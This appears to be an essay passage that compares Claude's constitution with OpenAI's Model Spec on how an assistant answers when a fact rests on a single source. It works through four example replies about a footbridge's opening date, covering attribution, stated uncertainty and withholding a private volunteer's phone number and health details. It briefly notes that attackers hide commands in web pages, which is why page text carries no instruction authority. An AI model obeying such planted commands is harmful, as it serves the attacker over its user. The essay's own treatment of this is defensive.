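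The two documents largely agree on honesty. Askell and colleagues treat it as part of being ethical, which they generally rank above being helpful, and OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users. Inventing an issue number for the newsletter would be unacceptable under either document.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. They also write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and they don't want Claude to hedge everything or refuse whenever it is in doubt. The October 2025 Spec instead ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

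That ranking is sensible for most questions, but it has no separate place for an answer that is confident, correct and attributed to its source. The phrase "according to the newsletter" describes the evidence for the date, but a model could mistake it for a hedge and drop it once its confidence in the date was high. Calibration has the same gap, since it doesn't require a model to mention that only one document supports its answer.

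Both companies also tell their models to respect creators' rights. This guidance mainly concerns copying creative work, such as song lyrics or long passages from books, and allows ordinary uses such as analysis and short quotations. Since copyright doesn't cover facts, a model can follow the guidance fully and still give the society's date without naming the society.

The society fits awkwardly into both schemes. The constitution distinguishes "principals", the people on whose behalf Claude acts, from others whose interests Claude should consider. The user is a principal, and the society is at most one of the others. Under the Spec, text on a web page has no authority as an instruction, so if the newsletter ends with "Please credit the society if you use this information", the model isn't obliged to obey. OpenAI has a strong reason for this rule, because attackers hide commands in web pages.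 But the model can treat the request as information about what the society wants, and honour it because that is fair and useful to the reader.

The guidance on privacy is firmer. The constitution lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh. OpenAI commits generally to protecting it, and tells its models not to give out private or sensitive information about people even when it is available somewhere online. OpenAI also lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" that spreads through social media as an example of a harmful mistake. A claim about a private individual that appears on one page carries both risks, since it may be true and private, or false and hard to disprove.

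Neither the constitution nor the October 2025 Spec has a rule for facts that only one document states, and OpenAI's list of the August changes doesn't mention one. The general principles suggest crediting the source, but a model has to infer that. Adding one sentence would mostly fix this: when a specific fact rests on a single source that the model can identify, the model should name the source and say that it found no other.

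### Four answers about the footbridge

Suppose first that the model knows the source and has checked it. The user has attached the newsletter, or the model has opened it on the society's website and read the sentence, and a search for other records has found nothing. It could reply:

> The footbridge opened on 14 May 1911, according to the June issue of the local history society's newsletter. I searched for another record of the date and didn't find one.

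The date comes first because the user asked for it. The credit acknowledges the society's work and is specific enough for someone to find the issue, without lecturing the user on sourcing. The user learns from the second sentence how thin the evidence is. If the society says in the newsletter that it took the date from the railway company's minutes, the model should add that, so the user knows where the evidence is and can see that the society had good grounds for its claim.

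In the second case the model recalls the date but isn't sure where it learned it, and has no search tool:

> I think it opened on 14 May 1911, but I'm going from memory and can't tell you the source. The local history society would be a good place to check.

This mentions the society as somewhere to ask, without claiming that the date came from there. If the model had written "according to the local history society" and the date was false, it would have damaged the society's reputation. With the current wording, the worst outcome of a false date is that a volunteer has to answer an email. If the date is right, the reader may well reach the newsletter, so the society gains something even though the model couldn't credit it.

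Next, suppose the model remembers nothing and finds the date by searching. The page it finds is a regional news site's repost, which has a line at the bottom crediting the society. The newsletter itself is no longer online:

> A regional news site gives the date as 14 May 1911 and credits the local history society's newsletter. I've read the article but couldn't open the newsletter.

When a news site reposts a history society's finding and credits the society, the model should link to the news site, because that is the page it read and the user can open. It should still credit the society, because the news site added nothing to the finding. Historians handle this by citing one work "as quoted in" another, so that they don't claim to have read both. If the repost had no credit line, the model could use the article's wording to search for an earlier version. If it found none, it should say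 that the news site names no source, and it shouldn't guess that a history society was behind the finding, however likely that seems.

The last case concerns a private person. After getting the date, the user asks who discovered it and how to contact them. Suppose the volunteer who found the date signed her article, and that she is also the person whose recent operation and home telephone number appear elsewhere in the same issue. The model could give the name on the article and then write:

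> She wrote it for the local history society, so the best way to reach her is through the society's own contact page.

The newsletter writer's name belongs in the answer because she signed the article and deserves credit for it. The model should leave out her telephone number, even though the same newsletter printed it and the user has a harmless reason for asking. The society can pass on a message, and she can decide whether to reply. The model also shouldn't say that it has found her number but won't share it, or that the newsletter mentions her health, because either remark would tell the user what to look for and where.

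If the user had asked about her operation instead, even an accurate citation would do harm by leading a stranger to the page. The model should then decline to discuss a private person's health and name no source.
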